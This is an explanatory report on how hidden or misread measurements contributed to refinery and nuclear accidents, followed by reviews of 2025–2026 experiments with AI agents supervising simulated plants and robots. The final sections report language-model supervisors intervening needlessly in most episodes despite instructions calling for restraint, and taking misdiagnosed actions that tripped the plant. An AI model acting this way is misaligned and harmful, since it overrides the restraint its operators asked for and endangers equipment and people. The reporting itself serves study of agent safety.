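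The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. Once the liquid rose past that span, the reading stayed plausible and slowly fell.

| Time | Actual level | Level according to the transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first filling, before 5 am | 13 ft | 8.95 ft |
| 11:16 am | 67 ft | 8.65 ft |
| 11:50 am | 98 ft | 8.4 ft |
| 12:42 pm | 140 ft | 8.0 ft |
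| 1:04 pm | 158 ft | 7.9 ft |

*Texas City Refinery explosion* (Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues, 2020) identifies the instrument as a displacer, which infers the level from the buoyant force on a body hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covers the body, a further rise adds no buoyancy, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density. The furnace was heating the liquid, which made it less dense, so the reading fell as the tower filled. The display did not indicate that the reading no longer measured the level.

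A separate high-level switch also failed to sound, and dirt inside the sight glass kept operators from checking the level by eye. Operators had reported the transmitter and the sight glass as faulty before the restart, but supervisors put off repairing the transmitter. When the pressure jumped at 1:14 pm, the board operator noticed that the alarm on the overflow drum had not sounded and kept treating the problem as trapped gas. Investigators later found a hole in that alarm's float.

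Simple arithmetic could have replaced the missing level reading. According to BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), feed entered at 20,000 barrels a day from 9:52 am, and product first left the tower at 12:58 pm. By then about 2,600 barrels had entered, or 70% of the tower's volume, enough to raise the level in a tower 12.5 feet wide by about 118 feet even before the liquid expanded from the heat. The outflow meter was also wrong, showing up to 4,700 barrels a day leaving through a closed valve, but subtracting this false flow would still have left a rise of about 90 feet. The startup procedure did not include this calculation, and the operator's screen for product leaving the unit did not show the feed coming in.

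### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The valve's indicator light, mentioned earlier, was misleading, and so was the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system. Operators used that level to judge how much water was in the reactor vessel because the plant had no instrument to measure it.

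In normal operation, a full pressurizer meant the reactor had plenty of water. With the valve at the top of the pressurizer stuck open, water in the reactor boiled and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the system as a whole was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The top of the core dried out, and about half of the core eventually melted.

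As at Texas City, the operators could have worked out the missing quantity from their instruments. The pressure and temperature of the cooling water together showed that it had reached its boiling point. US regulators later required plants to display the margin to boiling directly.

Thermocouples above the core gave a more direct warning, but the plant's computer printed question marks for readings above 700 °F. Later that morning, technicians measured the signals by hand and found some readings above 2,000 °F and others near 200 °F. Managers took this spread as evidence that the thermocouples were unreliable, but a badly damaged core could also have produced it.

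### Where each reading was lost

Each accident included all three kinds of missed reading.

| Accident | Never taken | Taken but not displayed | Displayed but discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosco Avon | Pressure drop across each bed | 56 temperatures at the field panel; true values above 1,400 °F | High temperatures at Beds 4 and 5, with an alarm |
| Texas City | Liquid level above nine feet | Feed flow, on the screen for product leaving the unit | High-level alarm, active from 3:09 am |
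| Three Mile Island | Water level in the reactor vessel | Core temperatures above 700 °F | Core temperatures measured by hand |

At Tosco, the decisive readings were displayed and discounted. At Texas City, the decisive reading was never taken. Three Mile Island began with a reading that nobody could take, the water level in the vessel, and got worse when managers dismissed the core temperatures. (Inspections that miss the thinnest part of a corroded pipe are usually cases of readings never taken.)

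Of the three accidents, only Tosco closely matches the example of the reactor with 100 tubes, in which a plant-wide quantity looks safe while one part is failing. The refinery measured make-up hydrogen flow for three reactors combined, and it measured the pressure drop across each whole reactor but not across each bed. At Texas City and Three Mile Island, operators made the opposite mistake of treating a reading from one place as a measure of the whole system. The three accidents are therefore better evidence for the broad claim that incomplete observations can mislead than for the narrower claim that averages can.

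### What the operators could have known

Hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how an event ended to overestimate how predictable it was, is a particular danger with Tosco because the table of temperatures is clearer than what the operators saw. The table comes from the data logger's stored file, which kept most readings only when they changed by more than 7 °F and did not exactly match the screen. The board operator remembered seeing about 690 °F at the Bed 4 outlet, not 823 °F. He also described temperatures swinging between 0, 1,200 and 650 °F, which investigators could not reproduce.

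One way to limit hindsight is to judge the operators only by rules written before the accident and readings they reported seeing. Tosco's 800 °F rule dated from 1991, and managers had reissued it in April 1996. The board operator saw about 890 °F at the Bed 5 inlet, and the strip chart for the same point went to the top of its scale, at 800 °F. By this standard, the operators should have depressurised the reactors, but they can't be faulted for failing to recognise 0 as extreme heat, because nobody had told them what it meant.

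Texas City is harder to judge. In its interim report, BP said that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed the startup procedure, although it conceded that the procedure was out of date. BP is probably right about the accident, since the procedure called for filling the tower to only about 6.5 feet and then letting liquid flow out. But the CSB found that operators often overfilled the tower on purpose, because a sudden loss of liquid could damage the furnace. They did not understand the danger of overfilling it.

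The cause of the hot spot at Tosco also remains uncertain. EPA blamed uneven flow through Bed 4 and rejected the idea that the poisoned catalyst had suddenly recovered. Abhari and Tomlinson suggest that it had and warn that such catalysts can recover quickly. If they are right, the belief that the catalyst was inactive was reasonable earlier in the day but became false with no direct sign of the change.

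### Overfilled towers and hot reactors that did no harm

Accident reports describe cases in which a hidden condition led to disaster. They rarely include how often the same condition did no harm, and without that number nobody can tell how dangerous the condition usually is.

The CSB examined computer records of 19 startups of the Texas City unit between April 2000 and March 2005. The level rose beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of them and stayed there for more than an hour in eight. Only one of the 15, the last startup in the records, led to an explosion. Even if the accident had been equally likely in all 19 startups, it would have had a 79% chance of happening in one of the 15. The record alone is therefore almost no evidence that exceeding the range is dangerous. The case that it is dangerous rests on the mechanism, because above nine feet the operators had no direct way to tell 13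 feet of liquid from 158.

The same record is why the operators ignored the high-level alarm, which had gone off 65 times in the 19 startups and been active for more than 50 hours. At Tosco, EPA found documents on three earlier temperature excursions, and operators remembered many more. Operators learn mainly from cases that ended well and investigators see mainly those that ended badly, so neither group has a fair sample.

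Studying only accidents also hides the downsides of caution. Abhari and Tomlinson advise operators to believe a high temperature reading when in doubt, citing a 1970 explosion at Exxon's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, where operators had dismissed a hot spot 17 days earlier as another corroded thermocouple. But most of that reactor's temperature indicators really had failed, and accident files do not count the needless shutdowns that a strict rule would have caused. Emergency shutdowns can also be dangerous. At Tosco, automatic depressurising once led to a failed pump seal and a release of flammable vapour. The advice still seems right for a runaway that can burst a pipe in seven minutes, but these accidents cannot show how far to extend it to slower or less destructive faults.

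### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent connected to the same instruments would have received the same false zeros at Tosco and the same falling level readings at Texas City. It might have calculated the true level at Texas City from the flows if its state summary included both.

An agent could also learn the operators' distrust of their instruments. An agent that studied the 18 earlier startups at Texas City would find the level out of range in 14 of them, with no explosion in any. It could reasonably conclude that an active high-level alarm is normal during a startup. An agent at Tosco with access to the maintenance history would have had good reason to suspect the instruments, as the operators did.

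Other causes were more specific to people. The Tosco operators were busy with a furnace and did not immediately notice the rising temperatures at the bottom of Bed 5. Software can check 96 temperatures every second without waiting for an alarm, and can continuously update a calculation of flow in and flow out. It is not biased by pride in keeping a unit running, although an agent rewarded for output could have a similar bias. But people can sometimes notice things that no instrument reports. Seconds before the explosion, someone driving past saw a pipe glowing red.

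The operators' response to doubt is also relevant to AI agents. They sent someone to the field panel as a probe, an action that gathers evidence without changing the system. A careful agent should often ask for more evidence too. But a full set of readings from the panel took about 45 minutes, and the process safety time was about seven minutes. An agent that waits for a check before it acts needs to know how long the check will take and what it will do if the result does not arrive in time.

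## Accidents in which inspection missed the thinnest pipe

The operators at Tosco and Texas City had minutes or hours to act on live readings. Owners of a corroding pipe usually have years, but a refinery has too much pipe to measure all of it. Inspectors measure a sample of points and assume the rest is in similar condition. In three refinery fires between 2012 and 2025, the part that failed had no measuring point.

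### From spot readings to a remaining life

Engineers divide pipework into circuits. CSB's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022) defines a circuit as piping made of the same material, under similar process conditions and subject to the same kinds of damage. A circuit consists of components, the straight lengths and fittings between welds. Inspectors mark condition monitoring locations (CMLs) on some components and measure the wall thickness there from time to time. A CML can include up to four spots around the pipe.

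The readings give a corrosion rate, which EPCLand, an engineering website, calculates in two ways:

- long-term rate = (original thickness − current thickness) / years in service
- short-term rate = (previous thickness − current thickness) / years since the previous reading

The remaining life is then

(current thickness − minimum allowed thickness) / corrosion rate.

Suppose a pipe wall was 0.322 inches (8.2 mm) thick when new, 0.277 inches five years ago and 0.262 inches today, after 30 years in service. The long-term thinning rate is 0.002 inches a year, and the short-term rate, over the last five years, is 0.003. If the minimum thickness is 0.140 inches, the pipe has 61 years left at the long-term rate and 41 at the short-term rate.

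This calculation applies only to the spot the inspector measured. Extending it to the whole circuit means assuming that unmeasured components corrode like measured ones. Cenosco, which makes inspection software, builds this assumption into its definition of a circuit as a section where engineers expect the same corrosion rate. The assumption is often reasonable, because many kinds of damage thin a whole circuit at a similar rate. When it is wrong, inspectors can't tell from the readings, because the thickness of an unmeasured component doesn't affect them.

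### Richmond, 2012

On 6 August 2012, an eight-inch pipe carrying hot oil burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Vapour from the oil engulfed 19 employees, all of whom survived, and about 15,000 people from the surrounding area later sought medical treatment. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) traced the failure to one 52-inch-long section of pipe whose wall had become extremely thin.

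Sulfur compounds in hot oil corrode steel, a process called sulfidation. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than carbon steel with more, and the specification for this pipe set no minimum silicon content. The length of pipe that burst contained 0.01% silicon, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16% and had thinned much less.

There was a CML on the elbow but none on the straight length. Inspectors usually put CMLs on elbows and other fittings because turbulence there tends to wear the metal fastest. But fittings generally contain more silicon than straight pipe, so at Richmond this sensible rule put most of the measuring points on the most resistant steel. In 2011 the refinery added 12 CMLs on straight pipe, bringing the total on the eight-inch line to 19, but none of the 19 was on the length that failed.

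In 2002, one inspector measured that length on his own initiative and found that about a third of its wall was gone. Chevron's guidelines allowed him to record extra readings only as notes, not as CML data, and nobody measured the length again.

Entering the reading in the database might not have been enough. The unit dated from about 1976, so by 2002 the pipe had lost an average of about 0.004 inches a year. At that rate, it would have stayed above its alert thickness of 0.14 inches until about 2020. It must have corroded much faster after 2002, perhaps because the oil was hotter. An employee's 2002 study had found that the line's operating temperature had risen. A permanent CML would have helped mainly by bringing inspectors back for a second reading.

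Chevron's corrosion specialists recommended in 2009 that refineries inspect every component of such lines. Staff at Richmond instead asked to replace the pipe with a more resistant steel. The team planning the 2011 maintenance shutdown refused because the CML data did not justify the work. The refinery thus left the thinnest components uninspected because of readings taken elsewhere on the line.

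Even those readings indicated that the line would thin to less than 0.14 inches before the next shutdown, in 2016. But an engineer had calculated that one small component could safely thin to 0.036 inches. Staff applied that figure to the whole eight-inch circuit and lowered the alert thickness to 0.10 inches, and the pipe passed. During the same shutdown, inspectors found parts of the adjoining 12-inch line so thin that the refinery replaced them. That line was the same age, was made to the same specification and carried the same oil. Managers used the good readings to judge the unmeasured pipe in the eight-inch line and did not treat the thinning in the 12-inch line as a warning about it.

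The CML data also misled the people who responded to the leak. An operator found the pipe dripping at about 3:50 pm. Inspectors told the group gathered there that the pipe would last until 2016, based on data as recent as two months old. The group reasoned that the leak must have a local cause, such as the pipe rubbing against a support, and that a clamp might fix it. Firefighters began stripping off the insulation to find the hole while the unit kept running. The leak grew and managers decided to shut the unit down, but the pipe burst before they could.

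The group's reasoning was valid if the readings represented the whole pipe, but the leak was a reason to doubt that they did. The observations were compatible with either a small hole in sound pipe or a long stretch of thin pipe, and working on the pipe with oil flowing through it was reasonable only in the first case. An AI agent given the same table of remaining lives could easily have made the same recommendation, but a list of the components that had no reading would have given it a reason not to.

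### Philadelphia, 2019

On 21 June 2019, a pipe elbow burst at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, in a unit that used hydrofluoric acid to make a component of petrol. The resulting fire caused three explosions, one of which threw a 38,000-pound piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River. Five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries. The property loss was about $750 million, and the company announced within a week that the refinery would close.

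Here, too, one component was made of the wrong steel. The elbow carried the stamp of the specified grade, but behind it CSB found a fainter stamp, "YOLOY", the trade name of an alloy rich in nickel and copper, which hydrofluoric acid corrodes faster. The table compares the elbow with three pieces near it, all originally 0.322 inches thick and about 46 years old. The refinery's default was to replace pipe once it had thinned to 0.180 inches. The corrosion rates and remaining lives are calculated with the formulas above.

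| Piece | Nickel plus copper | Thickness in 2019 | Average loss per year | Life left above 0.180 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed elbow | 2.58% | 0.011 in (thinnest spot) | 0.0068 in | None since about 1994 |
| Nearby elbow | 0.03% | 0.306 in | 0.0003 in | About 360 years |
| Nearby pipe | 0.02% | 0.307 in | 0.0003 in | About 390 years |
| Nearby pipe | 0.02% | 0.287 in | 0.0008 in | About 140 years |

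If the elbow thinned steadily, it was overdue for replacement for about 25 years while its neighbours appeared to have more than a century left. The mean of the four thicknesses is 0.228 inches, well above the replacement limit.

The refinery's owners raised the number of CMLs on the circuit from 41 in 2002 to 141 in 2019, but never put one on this elbow. The Philadelphia elbow failed while the straight pipe was sound, the reverse of what happened at Richmond, so no rule based only on a component's shape would have found both failures.

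Published guidance had warned about nickel and copper since 1999. A technical paper quantified the safe levels in 2003, but the industry's recommended practice did not require refineries to check every existing piece of pipe. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes that practice, changed it in 2021. Refineries must now inspect every carbon steel component and weld at least once in the parts of these units where they expect such corrosion. According to the new edition, most companies that had already done this found places that needed repair or replacement, so the problem seems to be common, though Philadelphia's elbow was an extreme case.

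### El Segundo, 2025

On 2 October 2025, a pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, starting a fire that burned until the next morning. Reuters' *Major Fire Shuts Units at Chevron's El Segundo Refinery* (2025) reported no injuries, but the refinery supplies 40% of the jet fuel used in southern California.

Chevron's own investigation found that the failure was in a 16-inch header, a large pipe that collects hot oil from a furnace through smaller pipes. The header's wall had corroded faster opposite the point where one of the smaller pipes joined it. There was no CML at that spot or at similar spots on the circuit's other headers. The refinery had chosen the inspection strategy for general sulfidation. The strategy for the particular type that occurred would have called for more CMLs. Staff had also failed to list the area as a potential CML.

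Readings at a condition monitoring location (CML) about three feet from the thin wall twice met Chevron's definition of an "integrity threat", but nobody wrote the recommendation that should have followed. Chevron says a wider inspection could have found the thin wall but would not necessarily have done so.

### Why the gap recurred

In response to the Richmond accident, Chevron replaced the matching pipe in a nearly identical crude unit at its El Segundo refinery before that pipe leaked. Paradies (2013), in *CSB Press Release*, reposted test results showing that it had lost up to 60% of its wall thickness. But the pipe that failed in 2025 was in a different unit and made of a different steel, with about 5% chromium.

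The industry's response was also narrow. After Richmond, CSB asked API to require refineries either to inspect every component once in circuits that might contain low-silicon steel or to replace the pipe. CSB accepted API's revised guidance (*Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2021), although the guidance said "should" where CSB had asked for a requirement. Even a strict requirement would not have covered El Segundo's chromium steel. According to Messer's *Board Action Report* (2026), a broader recommendation to inspect every piping component at least once came only in October 2025, the month of the fire.

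Chevron also set up a system to make sure that its refineries carried out new safety guidance. CSB accepted the system after a presentation by the company (*Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2017). Such a system can show that a refinery has completed an inspection programme, but the programme at El Segundo was designed for the wrong type of corrosion. Chevron says the actual type is not widely understood in the industry, which is only a partial excuse because the company had a strategy for it. However, Chevron concedes that even if the refinery had followed that strategy, it might not have put a CML where the pipe failed.

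The most likely explanation is that each remedy addressed only the last pipe to fail. Chevron's new recommendations partly repeat this pattern. They call for a company-wide check of similar furnace pipes, but the check may cover only a sample of the headers whose far side nobody has measured.

### The odds of finding one bad component

Suppose a circuit has N components, k of which are dangerously thin, and inspectors measure m of them, chosen at random. There are C(N, m) ways to choose m components from N, and C(N − k, m) of them miss every thin one. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

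1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m).

For a single thin component, this is just m/N. The table gives the probability for a circuit of 100 components.

| Components inspected | 1 is thin | 5 are thin | 20 are thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 90 | 90% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

Sampling detects widespread damage well but often misses a single bad component. If one of 100 components is bad, inspectors must check 95 to have a 95% chance of finding it, whereas if five are bad, checking 45 is enough to have that chance of finding at least one. Finding one of the five prevents an accident only if it prompts inspectors to look for the other four.

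Inspectors who measure the same ten components ten times still have only a 10% chance of finding the single thin one. The chance rises to 65% if they pick ten at random each time, and to 100% if they rotate through the circuit without repeats. They still need some fixed points, because repeated readings make the thickness at each point more certain and are needed to calculate a short-term corrosion rate. Rotation can also be too slow. The Philadelphia elbow failed after 46 years, and ten rounds of inspection at one every five years would take 50.

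The formula assumes that locations are chosen at random, but CMLs are not. After the Richmond fire, a laboratory tested seven pieces of the eight-inch line and found that four were low in silicon. A random choice of three of those seven pieces would include at least one low-silicon piece 97% of the time. So low-silicon steel was probably easy to find at Richmond, and inspectors missed it for years because they measured mainly fittings. The single thinnest length was harder to find, as the 12 CMLs added in 2011 showed.

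It also assumes that measuring a bad component reveals the damage. If a header is thin on only one of its four sides and inspectors measure one randomly chosen side of every header, they have only a 25% chance of finding the thin spot. Inspectors at El Segundo could have fully followed a rule to inspect every component and still missed the failure. Wintle, Sanderson and Schneider (2002), in *TWI Industrial Member Report Summary 750/2002*, warn that the assumptions behind simple calculations of this kind often fail in practice.

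### Estimating the thinnest spot from a sample

Where full inspection is impractical, engineers can use *extreme value analysis*, which models the worst readings from the measured areas, to estimate how thin the worst unmeasured spot is likely to be. An average is no use for this because, as BINDT's *EVA* points out, a leak needs only one fast-growing pit to go through the wall. *Application of Extreme Value Analysis to Corrosion Mapping Data* (Schneider, 2009) proposes using the method to predict the chance of failure in uninspected regions.

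In a common version, inspectors divide the measured area into equal blocks and record the greatest loss of wall in each. They then fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many values, which has a location μ and a spread β. The most likely value for the greatest loss across n blocks is

μ + β log n.

Suppose a sample gives μ = 0.050 inches and β = 0.010 inches, and the whole circuit has 1,000 blocks. The greatest loss is most likely to be about 0.050 + 0.010 × 6.9 = 0.119 inches. A wall that began at 0.322 inches would still be 0.203 inches thick at its thinnest spot, above Philadelphia's replacement limit.

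This estimate is useful if all the blocks are made of similar steel and corrode in similar conditions. It fails for a component like the Philadelphia elbow, which had lost 0.311 inches. Under the fitted model, the chance that any of the 1,000 blocks has lost that much is about one in 200 million. Extrapolation can only estimate the extremes of the population that inspectors sampled, so it misses a second population that they did not know was there. Benstock and Cegla (2017), in *Extreme value analysis (EVA) of inspection data and its uncertainties*, call the method useful for partial inspections but say that its output "cannot ever rival a full inspection".

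### The cost of full inspection

Inspecting every component is slow and expensive. Workers usually have to strip the insulation to find each weld, and they normally have to wait for a shutdown because the pipes run hot. Richmond's reliability department considered the programme important but beyond its budget and staff. The refinery tried a cheaper method, using bracelets that send waves along the pipe to monitor it continuously. It fitted them to only a small part of the line, and their data were unreliable.

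Suppose a unit has 1,000 components and a 1% chance that one of them will burst unless inspectors find it. If a burst costs $750 million, as at Philadelphia, full inspection prevents an expected loss of $7.5 million, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than $7,500 per component. This rough estimate leaves out injuries and lost production, but the 1% is a guess, and a burst in a less dangerous line would cost far less. The case for full inspection is therefore strongest for circuits that carry something highly flammable or toxic and could contain mixed steels.

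One complete inspection is not enough, because differences between steels show up as differences in thickness only after years of corrosion, and a later change in temperature or feed can speed up the thinning. The first full round is useful mainly because it shows inspectors where to put their permanent CMLs.

The alternative is to change the pipe's material so that a few readings can represent the whole pipe. CSB prefers steel with at least 9% chromium for lines like Richmond's. At that line's temperature, carbon steel corrodes about nine times faster than the chromium steel, and its corrosion varies more from one component to the next.

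## Experiments with AI agents running chemical plants and other physical systems

Researchers can repeat the same fault in a simulated plant, with the same noise, and change only what the agent sees or may do. This lets them test whether one more measuring point would have changed the outcome, which they can't do with a real refinery fire. In 2025 and 2026, several teams ran experiments of this kind with AI agents, a few of them on real equipment. Some agents failed because evidence was missing, but many failed even though they had the evidence they needed.

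### A language model above the controllers

The most thorough study, Alhazmi's (2026) *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, uses the Tennessee Eastman plant, a simulated chemical plant on which researchers compare fault detectors. Language models supervised the plant's ordinary controllers, which kept adjusting the valves every 36 seconds. The model decided what to do whenever a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. It received a state summary of at most 3,800 tokens and returned one diagnosis and one action. It could change a setpoint, run a prepared procedure such as a 25% production cut, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It could also switch on two ready-made control schemes: *composition trims*, which hold the mix of reactants at its target, and *overrides*, which cut production when reactor pressure nears its limit.

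Alhazmi used 13 scenarios, each lasting 48 simulated hours, and ran each with three sets of measurement noise, for 39 episodes per configuration. In five scenarios, the basic controllers are sufficient on their own, so the right decision is to do nothing. In another five, the basic controllers let the reactor pressure reach the limit at which the plant trips (shuts down automatically). In the last three, an order for a different grade of product requires more than these controllers can deliver.

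Three conventional setups ran on the same 39 episodes: the basic controllers alone, full control with both schemes on from the start, and a scripted supervisor. The supervisor had the same state summary and actions as the language models but followed nine fixed rules.

| Supervisor | Trips in 39 episodes | Needless interventions in 15 episodes | Correct final diagnosis | Mean production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
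| None (basic controllers) | 15 | 0 | – | 754 m³ |
| None (full control) | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 m³ |
| Nine fixed rules | 0 | 4 | 8% | 961 m³ |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 67% | 999 m³ |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 69% | 987 m³ |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 m³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 m³ |

The language models and the nine rules each rescued almost every episode that the basic controllers lost. Full control did too, while producing more. The models were clearly better than the rules only at naming the cause of the trouble and, by a smaller margin, at keeping up production.

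### One extra field in the state summary

In Alhazmi's first design, the state summary gave each safety limit as a margin, with the time left before the plant would reach the limit, but it gave the product grade only as a setpoint next to a measurement. When an order changed the grade from 54% to 40% of one component, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort did nothing in all three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 mol% off target.

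Alhazmi then added one derived field, the difference between the target and the delivered value, in the same layout as the safety margins. The model now switched on the composition trims in all three runs, and the offset fell to 0.2 mol%. Across all nine grade-change episodes, the mean offset fell from 4.8 to 0.3 mol%. The outcomes of the other 30 episodes did not change.

This experiment measured an effect of presentation and did not demonstrate the hidden-fault problem. Both numbers were in the summary from the start, and the model only had to subtract one from the other, so the new field did not rule out any possible state of the plant. The harm was also to product quality rather than safety. By contrast, an agent that sees only the mean of 100 tubes is missing an observation that no new layout can supply.

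The improvement also comes from only six runs of one scenario, three with the extra field and three without. In the other two grade-change scenarios, the model had already switched on the trims without the field. If the field had made no difference and three of the six runs had switched on the trims anyway, there would be a one in 20 chance that they were the three runs with the field. The effect is believable because it is large and its mechanism is simple. Alhazmi claims more broadly in the abstract that the derived quantities in the summary determine which conditions the supervisor can detect and correct, but the study added or removed only one such quantity.

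### Trips despite an exact forecast

Alhazmi's agents had better forecasts than any real plant could provide. Their simulator started from the exact values of all 50 state variables and included the disturbance under way. The agents could use it to predict an action's effects over the next 12 hours, and a separate screen used it to check each change of setpoint or control scheme over six hours. If poor observation were the only cause of unsafe actions, these forecasts should have prevented nearly all of them.

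Even so, 3 of the 156 episodes run by language models ended in a trip. All three trips came from the liquid level in the stripper, a column that purifies the product.

In one of them, the feed composition was varying in a way that the basic controllers could handle alone, and reactor pressure stayed near its normal 2,705 kPa. GLM-5.2 nevertheless diagnosed several faults at once and took five actions between hour 4.0 and hour 9.6. Together, these actions caused a slow surge that drained the stripper, and the plant tripped at hour 16.5. Reactor pressure alone would have made the plant look healthy, just as the mean temperature hides tube 37, but the agent's state summary gave the margin for every variable with a trip limit, including the stripper level.

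All five actions had passed the screen. The check on the last one started from the plant's true condition, so it included the effects of the earlier four, but it extended only to about hour 15.6, nearly an hour before the trip. A 12-hour forecast, which was available to the model, would have extended past the trip.

The other two trips began with a wrong diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve and was slow to switch on the composition trims. GLM-5.2 correctly identified a feed upset, but half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a feed loss that had not happened and adjusted the setpoints for it.

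The agents intervened needlessly far more often than they tripped the plant. They intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes where the right decision was to do nothing, even though their instructions called for restraint and the state summary included a forecast of the next six hours if they left the plant alone. Only one of the 40 interventions tripped the plant. But caution reduced production, and over all the episodes the language models produced 6% to 12% less than full control.

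Blocking unnecessary actions can also leave more of the work to operators. In a pilot with four scenarios, Alhazmi added a strict gate that allowed fewer interventions, and the share of time the agent ran the plant without handing over to an operator fell from 100% to 41%.

### A poor diagnosis that did no harm

Alhazmi also trained an ordinary fault classifier on 48 further scenarios and tested it on 16 others. The classifier was right 52.1% of the time. A fixed table then turned each diagnosis into an action, and the plant did not trip in any of the 16 scenarios. The result was the same when the table used the true fault labels instead of the classifier's guesses.

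The wrong guesses did no harm because the overrides kept the plant running in every family of disturbance that Alhazmi tested. A wrong diagnosis therefore usually led to a response that worked, as it would with the blocked channel and the faulty thermometer. Other options were less reliable when the feed composition changed, with doing nothing, adding cooling and cutting production by 25% each failing in 91% of cases.

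Counting only trips can therefore make a poor supervisor look good. In 192 runs of the 64 scenarios, the nine fixed rules avoided a trip 191 times, two more than full control. But under the fixed rules the plant spent an average of 39 time steps per run outside its constraints, compared with 3 under full control. The rules also intervened in 78 of the 135 runs that needed no intervention. Alhazmi did not run the language models on these 64 scenarios.

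### Failing to see danger and failing to foresee it

Every agent in Alhazmi's study had the relevant measurements. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) removed a sensor. Their robot arm was controlled by a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recorded trials how observations change when the robot acts. They distinguish an *estimation gap*, where the observations do not show whether the situation is unsafe now, from a *prediction gap*, where a failure is obvious once it happens but the observations do not show that it is coming.

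To create an estimation gap, one experiment had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The robot lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had both an ordinary colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much each camera reveals about safety. They estimated I(Y;X)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y ("safe" or "unsafe") and I(Y;X) is the part of that uncertainty that the observation X removes. The colour images removed 22% of it and the infrared images 80%. Accuracy made the colour images look much more informative, because a classifier that used only them was right 87% of the time. Most moments in the data were safe, so a classifier could score well without recognising the unsafe ones. When safe and unsafe moments counted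 equally, the score fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The label for overheating relies on an average, so it has the same defect it is meant to expose. The wax counted as overheated when the mean brightness of its whole area in the infrared image passed a threshold. If one small spot scorched while the rest stayed cool, the trial would still count as safe.

In the experiment on the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera showed a spill clearly, but only after it had begun. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake once.

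Without the missing sensor, Kim and colleagues could make the robot safer only by making it more cautious. They set it to stop at a lower predicted risk, aiming for it to spill a full bottle at most about 12% of the time.

| Sensors | Poured from a full bottle (spill) | Poured from an empty bottle (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

The camera-only robot treated the two bottles almost alike because they look the same from outside. It resembles the agent that never raises the feed because it cannot tell whether the coolant channel is clear. The touch sensor did not reduce spills further, but it let the robot pour far more often when pouring was safe.

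Training the wax robot differently had a similar effect. Kim and colleagues trained a world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones, then gave the robot only the colour camera. The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the colour images held no more information about safety than before. It had learned that lifting the pan helps, but not when to lift it, and usually did so well before the limit, at widely varying temperatures.

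### Checking actions instead of adding evidence

A system can check each action before the plant carries it out, instead of giving the agent more evidence. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares several ways to do this on a simulated reactor and distillation column with 20 fault scenarios. The agents had good local evidence, including principal component statistics and the variables that contributed most to each. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table shows how often it stopped with an agent.

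| Check on each action | GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly during a fault | GPT-5 nano, deciding once per event | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding once per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Approval by a second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

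Each figure comes from one run of each scenario, so differences of one or two stops mean little. Two other models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, stopped the plant seven or eight times under every check. The rules helped the smallest model most, perhaps because filling in the required record guided it towards a usable command. In four of the 20 scenarios, the condenser lost its cooling, and no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits.

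Two of the failures resemble the drained stripper. In one scenario, the drum that holds condensed liquid at the top of the column began to leak. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew out liquid even faster, and the plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. In another, the reactor's hydrogen vent lost capacity, and the agent cut production and changed the pressure setpoint again and again. This kept the plant running during the fault but unbalanced the column. The drum ran low, and the plant stopped about 50 minutes after the vent recovered.

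Giving the agent more context did not reliably help. Vyas and Mercangöz added an operating manual, details of the control loops and descriptions of the plant's dynamics to six scenarios in which the agent had failed. At best, 4 of 12 runs avoided a stop. In several trials the models proposed sending more liquid from the drum back to the column while the drum was draining, although they had its level.

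The simulated clock was paused while the agents chose an action, so the experiments did not test whether they could act within the process safety time. This plant stops about seven minutes after a reflux pump fails. The monitor took two minutes to confirm such a failure in a separate test, and Mistral 7B with the simulation check took almost seven minutes per decision on the study's hardware. On a running plant, Mistral 7B's correct action would have come too late. GPT-5 nano took about two minutes per decision with the same check.

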